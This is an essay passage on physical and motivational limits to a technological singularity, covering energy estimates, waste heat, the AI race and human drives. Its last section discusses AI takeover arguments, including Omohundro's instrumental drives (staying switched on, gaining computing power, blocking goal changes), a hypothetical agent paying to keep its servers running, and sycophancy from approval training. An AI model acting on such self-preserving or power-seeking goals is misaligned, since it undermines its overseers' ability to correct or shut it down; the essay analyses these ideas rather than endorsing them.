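Stiefel and Coggan assume that the human brain uses 12 watts. They set the margin for superhuman intelligence at three because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and they want the machine to stand above us as we stand above chimpanzees. They base the efficiency gap between chips and brains on a detailed simulation of part of a mouse's brain by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. Simulating ten million nerve cells drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. Stiefel and Coggan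 scale this up to the hundred billion cells of a human brain, correct for the slow speed, and conclude that chips are 2.7 × 10¹³ times less efficient than brains.

On these assumptions, a machine that surpassed a single person would need about 10¹⁵ watts, about fifty times the power humanity uses. A machine that surpassed all eight billion people together would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or about 2% of the Sun's output.

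The estimates are very sensitive to the inputs. In an earlier draft, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, the same researchers got figures a hundred times lower. They counted only eight million brains, assuming that about 1% of people do humanity's planning and spend a tenth of their lives on it, and used a different figure for the slowness of the simulation. The published efficiency gap also seems wrong. The scaled-up simulation draws 2.7 gigawatts, about 225 million times the power of a 12-watt brain, not 900 million times as they state.

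A factor of four hardly matters next to the main assumption that a machine has to carry out as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. A supercomputer would struggle to add two and two by simulating an abacus molecule by molecule, but addition doesn't require a supercomputer. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection and reply that clever shortcuts are too fragile to count as real intelligence, but this is the point in dispute.

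Sandberg gives several reasons to expect shortcuts. A standard model of a nerve cell takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond, while a simpler model that reproduces much of its behaviour takes 13. Hardware built for one purpose can save another factor of ten or a hundred. The largest savings may come from doing a task at a different level. For example, a person needs about an hour to sort a thousand items because every comparison passes through perception, memory and movement, whereas a computer sorts them directly in its memory in a tiny fraction of a second.

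He also shows that the answer depends largely on the estimate of the brain's computing power. One collection of estimates has a median of 10¹⁸ operations a second, while Sandberg himself has used up to 10²⁵ to be safe. At a current AI chip's 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, the first would take 500 kilowatts, which a large office building could supply, and the second would take 5 terawatts, which is more than the world's average electricity output.

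Existing systems also make the higher estimates hard to believe. AI models already complete some programming tasks that take people hours, running on chips that draw kilowatts. Stiefel and Coggan don't count success in limited fields as intelligence, and today's models do lack some human abilities. But Good's loop requires only skill at designing machines, not everything a brain can do.

In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, the roboticist Alan Winfield makes a related argument about *artificial evolution*, in which a computer generates many variants of a program, tests them and breeds from the best. He doubts that this method could produce human-level AI, because natural evolution used so much energy to produce humans. His upper bound for that energy is all the sunlight that living things have captured since photosynthesis began, which comes to 5.7 × 10¹² exajoules.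 (An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, and the world now uses about 630 a year.) His lower bound, about 8,000 exajoules, covers only the food that our direct ancestors and their breeding populations needed, from single cells to early humans.

The two bounds are far apart because nobody knows how much of the life around our ancestors was necessary. The lower bound leaves out plants, insects and everything else they ate or competed with. It also appears to be ten times too high, because the population sizes, generations and energy needs in Winfield's table multiply to about 800 exajoules, or roughly fifteen months of the world's current energy use.

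Winfield estimates the energy needed to evolve a human-level artificial mind, without claiming that engineers would have to repeat natural history. He starts from a robot controller with about 100 artificial nerve cells. Evolving it might take 1,000 generations of 100 robots and 9 million joules, about as much energy as a person eats in a day. He suggests that testing one creature with a brain as complex as ours could take 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times as much energy as testing one of these robots. With the same number of robots and generations, the total would be between 0.09 and 9 exajoules. The high end is about six years' electricity for all the world's data centres, which would be difficult but not impossible to supply. The energy demand becomes prohibitive if human-level minds need millions of generations, or whole artificial ecosystems to compete in, and Winfield thinks they probably do.

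Companies train today's leading models by calculating how each of a neural network's internal numbers contributed to an error and adjusting them all accordingly, while evolution has to try changes blindly. Winfield's argument is a good reason not to expect a singularity from artificial evolution alone, but it has little bearing on the methods companies use now.

### Why cheaper computing can use more electricity

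Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, or 47 gigawatts on average. In 2025 the agency projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, which implies growth of nearly 15% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put data centres' share of the world's electricity in 2024 at 1.5% and report that their demand had grown by 15% a year over the latest five years. They describe this as AI's consumption, although data centres also store photographs, stream films and process payments.

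One forecast has AI using as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. That date holds only if all other consumption stays almost flat. If other consumption grows at the forecast's own rate of 2.9% a year, AI would match it nearly a decade later, and only if data centres' electricity use grows by 15% a year throughout.

An older forecast shows how such projections can go wrong. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) predicted that the Internet would need all the world's electricity by about 2062, which would prevent a singularity unless computers changed fundamentally. It assumed that stored information would double every two years or faster. At the time, the Internet and other information technology used about 2% of the world's electricity. If their electricity use had also doubled every two years, they would have needed all of today's supply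 by about 2024. The 2062 date corresponds instead to linear growth, equivalent to adding the output of 30 nuclear power stations every year. Stored information did grow enormously, but the energy needed to store and process each unit fell almost as fast.

This supports the case for efficiency, but greater efficiency may not reduce total energy use. If each task takes less energy, it costs less, so people run more tasks. Economists call this the *rebound effect*. When it is large enough to raise total energy use, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

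Suppose that the energy for a task falls to a quarter of what it was, and the price falls with it. If people then run three times as many tasks, total energy use drops by a quarter. If they run eight times as many, it doubles. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor g and demand responds to price with an elasticity ε, the number of tasks grows by a factor of gᵉ with e = ε, and total energy use changes by this factor:

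g^(ε − 1)

Total use falls when ε is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. Cheap fuel does not lead people to drive eight times as far, because they have only so many hours in a day. Demand for machine thinking has no such limit, because AI systems can add to it themselves. One system can call on a hundred others to check its work.

Sandberg reports that in the years before the AI boom, the world's computing capacity grew by 58% a year while efficiency improved by about 56%, so electricity use barely changed. The recent growth of 15% a year means that demand is now rising faster than efficiency. This is partly because computing has become cheaper, but models have also become more useful, and investors have spent heavily on data centres that are not yet profitable.

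Zhu and Zhu describe four paths that civilisation could take. Without AI, energy use grows until the planet cannot get rid of the heat. With AI, people can put all the energy it saves into more computing, which brings energy use back to about today's level, or they can keep some of the savings and let energy use settle lower. On the fourth path, civilisation expands until it has used almost all of the Earth's capacity to shed heat. Zhu and Zhu also argue that growth is a physical imperative of living systems and that halting the growth of AI would be contrary to nature. But energy use levels off on two of their own paths, which weakens this argument. Whether people would accept such a limit depends partly on their inherited appetites.

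### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A data centre, for example, turns its electricity into warm air or water. Humanity uses 20 terawatts, which comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the same figure and compares it with the 2.7 watts per square metre of extra warming from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. The greenhouse warming is now almost 70 times stronger, but waste heat would remain even if every power station stopped emitting carbon dioxide.

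Suppose that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, which is close to its recent average. It then rises about tenfold in every century:

| Years from now | Energy use (terawatts) | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | About 1/70 of today's greenhouse warming |
| 100 | 200 | 0.4 | About 1/7 of today's greenhouse warming |
| 200 | 2,000 | 4 | Roughly the effect of doubled carbon dioxide |
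| 300 | 20,000 | 40 | One-sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs |
| 380 | 110,000 | 220 | Nearly all the sunlight the Earth absorbs |

Balbi and Lingam give a simple formula for the resulting temperature. A planet sheds heat by radiating it into space, and the radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature. For small amounts of waste heat, this means:

rise in temperature ÷ present temperature ≈ waste heat ÷ (sunlight × fraction absorbed)

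Waste heat of 4 watts per square metre would raise the Earth's average surface temperature of 288 kelvins by about 0.4%, or 1.2°C. This assumes that sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere and that 70% of it is absorbed. The real figure would be higher, because warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The same feedback amplifies the warming from carbon dioxide.

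In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, Chaisson (2014) calculates that warming the Earth by 3°C would take extra heat equal to about 4% of what the Sun supplies, or 4,800 terawatts. If energy use grew by 2% a year, humanity would produce that much heat after eight doublings, or about 280 years. In a scenario he considers more realistic, population levels off at nine billion by 2100, and poor countries catch up with rich ones by the middle of the next century, after which energy use everywhere grows by 1% a year. The 3°C rise would then come about 320 years from now, only slightly later. Balbi and Lingam likewise find that growth in energy use of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years.

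The amount of heat added to the planet depends partly on the energy source. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion add heat by releasing stored energy, whereas wind turbines and solar panels use energy that was already arriving from the Sun. Solar panels can still warm the planet if they are darker than the ground beneath them. A panel that reflects 10% of the light, on ground that would have reflected 30%, absorbs an extra fifth of the sunlight. If it also converts a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, it adds as much heat as using the same amount of electricity from a nuclear reactor would. Over dark forest or sea, panels add almost no extra heat. But supplying 2,000 terawatts with such panels would take more than a third of the world's land, so avoiding the heat would leave much less room for farms and wild species.

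Fuel would not be the first constraint. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors might burn, holds 15.8 × 10¹² exajoules of energy. At today's rate of energy use, it would last 25 billion years, longer than the Sun will. If energy use grew by 2.1% a year, it would last about 940 years. Twice as much deuterium would add only about 32 years, the time in which energy use doubles at that rate.

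All these dates depend on growth continuing, and earlier forecasts have overestimated it. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, wrote in 1969 that heat from human activity would rival the Sun's in less than two hundred years at the growth rate of the time. That would have required growth of about 5% a year. Growth averaged 2.1% between 1964 and 2024, and at that rate the same point would come about 460 years after Budyko wrote. Much of the growth also came from a rising population, which may level off this century. Chaisson replies that energy use per person will keep rising as long as culture advances, but Sandberg notes that the world average had stayed roughly level since the 1970s.

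Machines could bring back the old growth rates. Human population growth slowed as families became smaller, but nothing comparable has to slow the growth in the number of computers. Nachtrieb and Smith therefore consider what would happen if the world's energy use grew by 15% a year, as that of data centres does. Under their formula, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C in more than 400 years at the historical growth rate, but in only 60 to 70 years at 15%. However, their calculation starts from the whole world's energy use, and data centres account for only about one four-hundredth of it. Starting from data centres alone adds another 40 years, and their energy use would have to keep growing by 15% a year for a whole century, increasing more than a millionfold.

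### Which limits come first?

Zhu and Zhu expect heat to become the main bottleneck for AI within the next few decades, but their own premise of exponential growth does not support this. If data centres' electricity use grows by 15% a year for forty years, it will reach about 12.6 terawatts. That is more than three times the electricity the world now generates, but it would add only 0.025 watts per square metre of heat, less than a hundredth of today's greenhouse warming. Data centres would need new power stations and the lines to connect them long before heat stopped their expansion.

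Zhu and Zhu answer that ecosystems may tolerate much less heat than a simple calculation suggests, because a system under growing stress can shift abruptly to a new state. Such tipping points are a serious concern, but if the Earth is close to one, greenhouse gases are pushing it there thousands of times harder than the heat from data centres is. For now, the fuel used to generate data centres' electricity matters more than the heat they give off.

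Heat can still matter locally. Chaisson reports that air conditioners make some streets in Tokyo about 2°C warmer, both by expelling heat from offices and by consuming energy. A cluster of large data centres could warm a river or use much of a dry region's water without measurably changing the planet's temperature.

Materials are a different kind of limit, because using a metal does not destroy its atoms. A capable enough industry could recycle copper or use more energy to extract it from poorer ores. Shortages would still slow growth while new mines opened, because opening a mine can take longer than developing several generations of chips. Over the long run, cheap energy and clever engineering can extend the supply of metal in a way they cannot extend the planet's capacity to shed heat.

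Living systems are the hardest to replace. Greenhouse warming is already large enough to harm them, and engineers don't know how to make a substitute for an extinct species. This makes Peacock's objection stronger than the calculations about boiling seas, which depend on centuries of exponential growth. The danger he describes requires only that people continue to damage the biosphere while their technology still depends on it.

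Moving computing into space would remove some of these limits. Satellites in suitable orbits have nearly constant sunlight, and their heat never enters the atmosphere. Zhu and Zhu warn that cooling a computer in space is harder than people imagine, because heat can leave only as radiation in a vacuum. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.2 square kilometres of flat radiators at 27°C, radiating from both sides.

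They also point out that a launched data centre has to run long enough to offset the heat of its launch. That need not take long. Suppose a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of equipment, and each tonne supports 50 kilowatts of computing. The methane releases about 5 × 10¹³ joules, and running the computers in space would keep that much heat off the Earth in about four months. Manufacturing and repairing the equipment would lengthen that time.

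Only some industries could move to space. A data centre can send its product home by radio using almost no energy, but a steelworks or a farm cannot. Beaming power back to Earth would defeat much of the purpose, because the energy turns into heat wherever people use it. By Chaisson's calculation, collecting 4% more sunlight in space and sending it to the ground would warm the Earth by 3°C. Even if every data centre left Earth, more than 98% of today's electricity use would remain, along with the greenhouse gases already in the air.

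An industry in space that could mine its own metals and build its own chips would no longer depend on the Earth's farms or forests. It would still need sunlight, materials and somewhere to radiate its heat, and continued growth would eventually strain those too. Nachtrieb, of MIT, and Smith, of the space company Blue Origin, think energy use can keep growing only if civilisation expands beyond the Earth. Their calculations support that conclusion but do not show that an intelligent civilisation has to keep using more energy.

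## Do inherited human drives explain the push towards a singularity?

The push to build ever more powerful machines has to come from the builders or from the conditions they work under, because nothing in physics forces a civilisation to build them. One account traces the push to evolution and treats the pursuit of a singularity as animal behaviour, which a biologist could explain much as they would explain a stag's fights or a squirrel's hoarding. On this account, the desires behind it are inherited drives, even if the builders say they want to cure disease or explore the universe.

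### Old desires in new surroundings

In *How to solve the problem of inherited behavior patterns*, the palaeontologist Olev Vinn (2025) argues that any technological species may start out with inherited behaviour that suits its natural habitat but endangers its civilisation. Among human drives, he worries most about the desires for status and for control over resources, which he blames for overconsumption and war. He considers curiosity less harmful, but thinks it can lead people to use dangerous technologies too early, which is the part of his account most relevant to AI.

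Vinn also suggests why these desires might have no natural stopping point. Animal populations often grow more slowly as they become crowded, for instance when their members fight or eat one another. He argues that the problems of a technological civilisation are too unlike those of the wild to trigger such checks. A large meal satisfies hunger, but the desire for rank is harder to satisfy because rank is relative. Someone who doubles her fortune gains no rank if her rivals double theirs. Two AI companies that both want to be first could go on outspending each other long after either had enough computers for any practical purpose.

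As evidence of inheritance, Vinn cites the finding that all psychological traits show substantial genetic influence, though no behavioural trait is completely heritable. This is weaker support than it seems, because heritability measures how far genetic differences explain the differences between people in a population, not whether a trait is universal or what it evolved for. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, yet the heritability of finger number is low, because most people with fewer lost them in accidents. High heritability for ambition would mean that genes help explain why some people are more ambitious than others, not that everyone has an inherited drive to dominate.

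Culture also plays a large role in Vinn's examples. He calls it the main control on human social instincts, and contrasts Christianity, which condemns greed as a sin, with modern schools and universities, which often present billionaires as role models. The medieval Church enforced lifelong monogamy in societies that had once allowed powerful men several wives. If the same instincts are compatible with all of these arrangements, we can't predict what a society will do from the instincts alone. Vinn still thinks culture is too weak to save civilisation, and hopes that genetic engineers will eventually rewrite the instincts.

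In *The Human Ecology of Overshoot*, the ecologist William Rees (2023) argues that humans share three predispositions with all other species. Unless something holds them back, their populations can grow exponentially, they tend to consume all the resources they can get, and they spread into every suitable habitat they can reach. Technology amplifies these tendencies by turning new materials into resources and making new places habitable. The human range is already ten times the upper limit that a comparison with 523 other mammals would suggest, and Rees sees plans to mine asteroids or settle Mars as a continuation of this expansion. Culture could restrain it, but he thinks an economy built on endless growth encourages it.

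The first of these predispositions is only a capacity, since any population in which births exceed deaths by a constant percentage grows exponentially, whatever its members want. The tendency to consume everything depends on circumstances, as Rees's own explanation shows. He writes that our ancestors benefited from eating all they could because they could not preserve food and competed with neighbouring tribes. A freezer removes the first reason, and an enforceable agreement with the neighbours removes the second. The Swiss village of Törbel, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom made famous, adopted a rule in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The villagers presumably had the same inherited desires as anyone else, but they did not use up the pasture.

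Inherited drives also cannot explain the large differences in what people consume. According to figures Rees quotes, the top tenth of emitters caused almost half of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions in 2021 and the bottom tenth caused 0.2%, though the two groups have much the same biology. *Scientists' warning on affluence* therefore puts the most weight on consumption by rich households and the economic systems that encourage it. Population also matters less directly than Rees implies. As *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* recounts, the demographer Ansley Coale pointed out in 1968 that even half as many Americans could poison their air and water if nobody regulated their waste.

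Merz, Barnard and colleagues (2023), in *World scientists' warning*, describe overshoot as the result of a "behavioural crisis" driven by economic growth, marketing and pronatalism (social pressure to have children). They argue that people have deliberately exploited impulses that were once adaptive. A car advertisement, for example, can appeal to an inherited desire for rank. Rees is one of the paper's eleven authors, so it is not independent support for his view, but inherited desires play a smaller part in its account than in his. Companies would have less need to advertise if people automatically consumed everything within reach, and nobody would need to press people to have more children if they already had as many as they could feed.

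The same impulses can also encourage restraint. *Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action* argues for using human nature to protect the environment. A desire for status might lead someone to buy a sports car or, in a different neighbourhood, to install solar panels where others can see them.

### Does evolution favour whoever uses the most energy?

Another version of the account does not depend on any particular desire. In 1922 the American mathematician Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection favours organisms that capture more energy and use it to survive and reproduce. As long as some available energy remained unused, he thought, selection would tend to increase the total flow of energy through the living world. The ecologist Howard Odum developed this into the *maximum power principle* and applied it to ecosystems and economies. "Power" here means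 the rate of energy use, as in physics, not authority over people. If the principle holds for societies, those that build the most power stations and data centres will tend to displace the others, even if none of their members cares about dominance.

Maximum power is different from maximum efficiency, as a battery and a motor show. If the battery has voltage V and internal resistance r, and the motor has resistance R, the efficiency η and the useful power P are:

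η = R ÷ (R + r)

P = (V² ÷ r) × η × (1 − η)

Useful power peaks when efficiency, η, is one half. At 90% efficiency, η × (1 − η) is 0.09, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so the motor gets only 36% of the power it could have. Odum and his colleague Richard Pinkerton argued in 1955 that living systems face the same trade-off, and that an efficient organism can lose to a less efficient one that works faster.

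Laboratory experiments support the principle under some conditions. The ecologist John DeLong reported in 2008 that it predicted the winners when pairs of species competed for the same resources. But when bacteria share a flask, using sugar efficiently gives a cell no advantage, because less efficient neighbours consume whatever it saves. In 2013 Herwig Bachmann and colleagues published an experiment in which lactic acid bacteria grew in separate droplets, so that each cell's descendants kept the sugar it saved. Variants that grew more slowly but got more growth from each unit of sugar took over.

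Post Carbon Institute's *Optimum Power* proposes an "optimum power principle" to describe restraint, which it presents as common in nature and human history. This principle and its opposite each have supporting examples, so together they predict very little until someone specifies when each applies. For example, the droplet experiment suggests that restraint can be beneficial when rivals cannot take what you leave.

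The evidence from human history is mixed. Industrial societies conquered or absorbed many societies that used less energy. Yet Americans use about a fifth less energy per person than they did in the 1970s, partly because factories abroad now make more of their goods, and this decline has not made the United States weak. Humanity's total demands on nature are still rising, as Rees would reply, but that does not show that selection is responsible. There are only about two hundred countries, and they seldom die out or leave copies of themselves, so there has been little opportunity for selection among them.

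### What falling birth rates show

Birth rates allow a more direct test. If people tend to multiply whenever conditions permit, families should be largest where food is plentiful and few children die. South Korea has ample food, good medicine and a life expectancy of more than 80 years, yet its birth rate fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to 0.72 in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. At the 2023 rate, 100 people would be followed by 34 in the next generation and 12 in the one after.

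Ecologists write the growth rate of a population as births minus deaths per head:

r = b − d

Bradshaw (2026) defines an environment's carrying capacity as the largest population it can sustain indefinitely, and calculates it as the average population size at which the growth rate approaches zero. In most animals, growth stops because crowding and hunger raise the death rate or lower the birth rate. In South Korea, however, the birth rate fell below the death rate even though resources were plentiful. Zero growth alone therefore does not show that a human population has reached an ecological limit.

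In *Overshoot*, a commentary from the same year, Rees (2023) acknowledges the decline and writes that falling populations in rich countries should be a cause for celebration, since each high-income consumer puts as much pressure on the Earth as ten to twenty people living near subsistence. He also notes that the economy has grown more than a hundredfold in two centuries while the population has grown eightfold, so output per person has risen at least twelvefold. People who could have spent their wealth on more children spent much of it on other things. This is consistent with the claim that people keep acquiring more, but not with the claim that they expand like other species, which turn extra food into extra offspring.

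Small families are compatible with an evolutionary explanation. Contraception has separated sex from reproduction, and parents who want their children to gain status may now have one child and spend heavily on tutors. This is plausible, but if a desire for status explains large families in one century and small ones in the next, we cannot use family size to test that explanation.

The fall in birth rates was also much too fast for genetic change to explain, since South Korea's collapsed in about two generations. Customs and opportunities can evidently change even reproductive behaviour, which one would expect natural selection to shape most strongly. The desire to build ever larger machines, which has had far less time to evolve, may be no harder to redirect.

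### Competition and the AI race

Vinge connected the account to AI. As Fisher and Severini point out, his 1983 case for a coming singularity did not include competition. A decade later he added the desire for competitive advantage to accelerating technology and the intelligence explosion as a reason to expect one. Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government feared the outcome, because each advance in automation brings an "economic, military, even artistic" advantage. A ban, he argued, would only ensure that someone else reached the singularity first. His notes for a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), include a military arms race among the ways a sudden singularity might begin, along with a marketing coup and an innocent experiment.

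Vinge attributed this partly to natural competitiveness, but the advantage could be enough by itself. Suppose two companies each decide whether to wait until a technology is safer or to race ahead. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 | 1 |

The company does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, racing gets it 5 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing gets it 1 instead of 0. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by waiting. Their directors need not enjoy competition or care about rank. They might be altruists who each fear that the other company would use the machine badly.

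Institutions can change the result without changing anyone's desires. If inspectors could detect racing and impose a penalty of 3, racing would yield 2 or −2, and waiting would be better in both cases. The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. Vinge observed that losers today can often adopt the winners' methods and join their enterprises. If coming second were worth 2 instead of 0, a company whose rival was already racing would do better to wait.

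Fisher and Severini add that the belief that human-level AI is coming itself creates pressure to build it first. Suppose winning would be worth $10 trillion, and a large investment would raise a company's chance of winning by ten percentage points if such AI is possible. Investors who think there is a 1% chance that it is possible should be willing to pay up to $10 billion, and those who think the chance is 10% should be willing to pay up to $100 billion. One company's spending may then persuade others that the goal is realistic, and people who predict a race towards an inevitable singularity can help start it.

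In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* (2026), the environmental campaigner Dave Rollo describes the AI race as an extreme case of the pursuit of growth and calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania". He works for an organisation that campaigns for an economy of stable size, so he was likely to see the race this way. But he also writes that people "invented" the growth imperative in the mid-twentieth century. If so, natural selection cannot have produced it. He attributes the race to two incentives, the returns from replacing human labour and the rivalry between great powers.

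The timing of investment in AI also favours an explanation based on incentives. Governments and companies cut their spending on AI in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, when results disappointed them. Inherited drives were practically the same then as they are now, so they cannot explain why the race starts, stops and starts again.

Incentives do not explain everything, though, since they work only on people who want something. A desire for rank would explain well why some of the richest people in the world keep competing to build AI when more money could hardly make them more comfortable. Curiosity matters too. *The New Yorker* reported in 2015 that when Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to today's AI systems, was asked why he continued despite expecting governments to misuse the results, he answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Inherited drives probably supply much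 of the motivation for the race, while institutions do more to determine whether that motivation goes into AI, cathedrals or football.

### What would refute the account?

The claim that inherited drives contribute something to the race towards a singularity is almost impossible to refute, because every human action draws on some inherited capacity. A bolder claim is that these drives would push any capable society towards a singularity, whatever its institutions. A counterexample would be a society that could build superhuman machines and expected to profit from them, but chose for generations not to.

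Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. Sweden gave up its weapons programme, South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, and Germany and Japan could make their own but have not. Countries can evidently resist a competitive advantage. But nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Vinge's argument requires only one builder. Rollo reports that Bloomington, Indiana, where he sits on the city council, became the first city to adopt a resolution for a moratorium on human-level AI. This is weak evidence of restraint, because a city gives up much less by such a resolution than an AI company would.

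To separate drives from incentives, one would have to change the incentives and watch what the same people do. If an enforceable treaty removed the profit and the military advantage, and the companies then lost interest, incentives would have been the main cause. If researchers carried on in secret and at their own expense, the case for a drive would be much stronger. A smaller test would compare engineers with the same pay and information. If those who score highest on measures of dominance are also the keenest to race, personality matters as well as circumstances. That result still would not prove that dominance evolved for the reasons Vinn gives.

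### Immortality and salvation

Some people want a singularity for reasons that have little to do with beating a rival. Kurzweil was 22 when his father died of a heart attack in 1970, at the age of 57. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says this loss first drew him to the possibilities of future technology. He has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and expects an AI to recreate his father from them, DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him. Max More, a founder of the Extropians, a futurist movement, said in 1994 that the need for transcendence seemed "deeply built into humanity".

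The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that people now expect from technology what they once sought from God. Since nobody can know what follows a singularity, people can project their best hopes or worst fears onto it, as they do with death. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci found that popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which the faithful feel trapped in a corrupt world and expect to enter a new one in purified bodies. Kurzweil and Moravec replace the purified body with a computer.

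Predictions of a singularity resemble earlier stories about a sudden end to death, but this does not show that inherited drives caused them. Almost any story about a sudden end to death would resemble the earlier ones. Geraci also thought that such promises help researchers win prestige and money, an incentive like those in the AI race.

Fear of death may be one psychological cause. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed *terror management theory* in 1986. It holds that people share other animals' drive to survive but, unlike them, know they will die. To control their fear, people cling to beliefs that promise immortality, either literally or through something that outlasts them, such as a nation. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot applied the theory to hopes of living on as software in *Software Immortals* (2012).

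In a typical experiment, some volunteers write about their own death and others about an unrelated subject. All then judge two essays, one that praises their country and one that criticises it. In early studies, those who had written about death more strongly preferred the favourable essay. But Many Labs 4, a large project that repeated one of these studies at many sites, found essentially no effect, though supporters of terror management theory disputed its methods. Even a reliable effect on patriotism would be weak evidence about belief in a singularity. A direct test would measure whether reminders of death make people expect superhuman AI sooner, or think it more likely to save them.

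Vinge does not fit the theory as well as Kurzweil does. He thought human extinction was possible, and wrote that he would feel more comfortable if the singularity were a thousand years away instead of twenty. Even immortality troubled him. In *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his 1993 essay, he wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might have little in common with its earlier self. His fears can also be counted as apocalyptic, since an apocalypse includes destruction as well as salvation, but a theory that fits both hope and dread is hard to test. Fear of death also does not explain why investors who expect to die at the usual age pay for data centres.

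### Does it matter where a wish comes from?

Even if Kurzweil's forecasts did begin in grief, they could still be correct. For centuries, alchemists tried to turn lead into gold, largely to get rich, and their methods were useless. In 1980, physicists in California used a particle accelerator to turn a tiny amount of bismuth into gold, at a cost far greater than the gold was worth. Whether this was possible depended only on the structure of atomic nuclei, not on anyone's greed. Whether machines can surpass people, or keep them alive for centuries, likewise depends on facts about computers and bodies.

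A forecaster's motives matter when we are asked to take their word for something. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2009 he predicted that by 2024 technology would be able to restore his body to a biological age of forty, which has not happened. The forecast closer to his deepest wish failed, and although two forecasts prove very little, they suggest that we should ask for more evidence when a forecaster has more reason to hope a prediction comes true.

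The same caution applies to pessimists. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributes his fear of AI to being "mildly depressed", and that the investor Marc Andreessen accuses some of those who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would protect them from competitors. If discrediting someone's motives refuted their forecast, we would have to reject almost every forecast about AI, including forecasts of little change.

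An inherited origin does not make a wish bad. Vinn lists parental instincts among the drives that can cause trouble, because people who want the best for their own children may take more than their share. But the same instincts probably contribute to the wish to leave those children a habitable planet. Natural selection favoured parental care, rivalry and the fear of death because they helped our ancestors leave descendants, which gives us no basis for deciding which of them to act on. A person who takes antibiotics is also acting on an inherited fear of death. Whether it would be good to live for five hundred years depends on what such a life would be like and how much it would harm other people.

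## Would artificial minds have drives of their own?

An artificial mind would not necessarily share its builders' inherited drives, but it might pursue goals. Researchers disagree about whether survival and power would be among them. Some argue that such drives come from natural selection, which has not shaped AI systems. Others answer that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to keep running and gather resources, whatever its origins. Machines might also pick up human motives from the writing they learn from.

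### Intelligence without ambition

In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that stories of AI takeovers project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. He wondered why so few people imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate civilisation. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in *Scientific American* in 2019. They wrote that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. People want to dominate because they descend from social animals that competed with one another, and machines have no such ancestors.

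The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) gives the fullest recent version of this argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He starts from the fact that living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die. Unlike a river in a drought, a thirsty animal looks for water, because natural selection eliminated the animals that didn't. Selection also gave animals internal warnings, such as a bitter taste that makes them spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill them. Heylighen calls these mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they reject harmful actions in advance, in place of natural selection. He argues that selection also favours a desire for dominance, because the highest-ranking animals eat first when a group competes for scarce food.

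An AI system has no such history. It does not build its own parts, and data centre staff keep its electricity flowing. Heylighen writes that if the power failed, the system would just stop, without trying to restore the supply. People select AI for its usefulness to them, which favours submission over ambition. Training on human approval has tended to make models sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree too readily. He concludes that AI has preferences it acquired from people but no inherent drive to survive, and that we need not worry about it wanting to enslave or exterminate us. He makes an exception for agents that copy themselves with variations, since natural selection could act on them.

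This is a convincing argument against the idea that intelligence alone would make a machine want to rule. The argument from usefulness is weaker. People have bred dogs to be useful for thousands of years, and they bred some to be aggressive because they needed guard dogs. Customers may likewise want AI agents that push through obstacles, outbid competitors or win battles. A chatbot's indifference to a power cut is also poor evidence about other systems, because a chatbot has no job that outlasts the conversation. An agent that rented its own servers and had a month of work left might well pay to keep them running.

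### Reasons to survive that do not come from evolution

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. The robot could win more games if it stayed switched on, obtained more computing power and stopped anyone from changing its goal. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but they are instrumental goals, which a machine would pursue only because they help with something else. They need not be lasting dispositions like hunger. For example, a robot that has to monitor a volcano for a year has a reason to avoid lava until it sends its last reading, but that reason then disappears. A person doing the same job would still avoid lava after finishing it.

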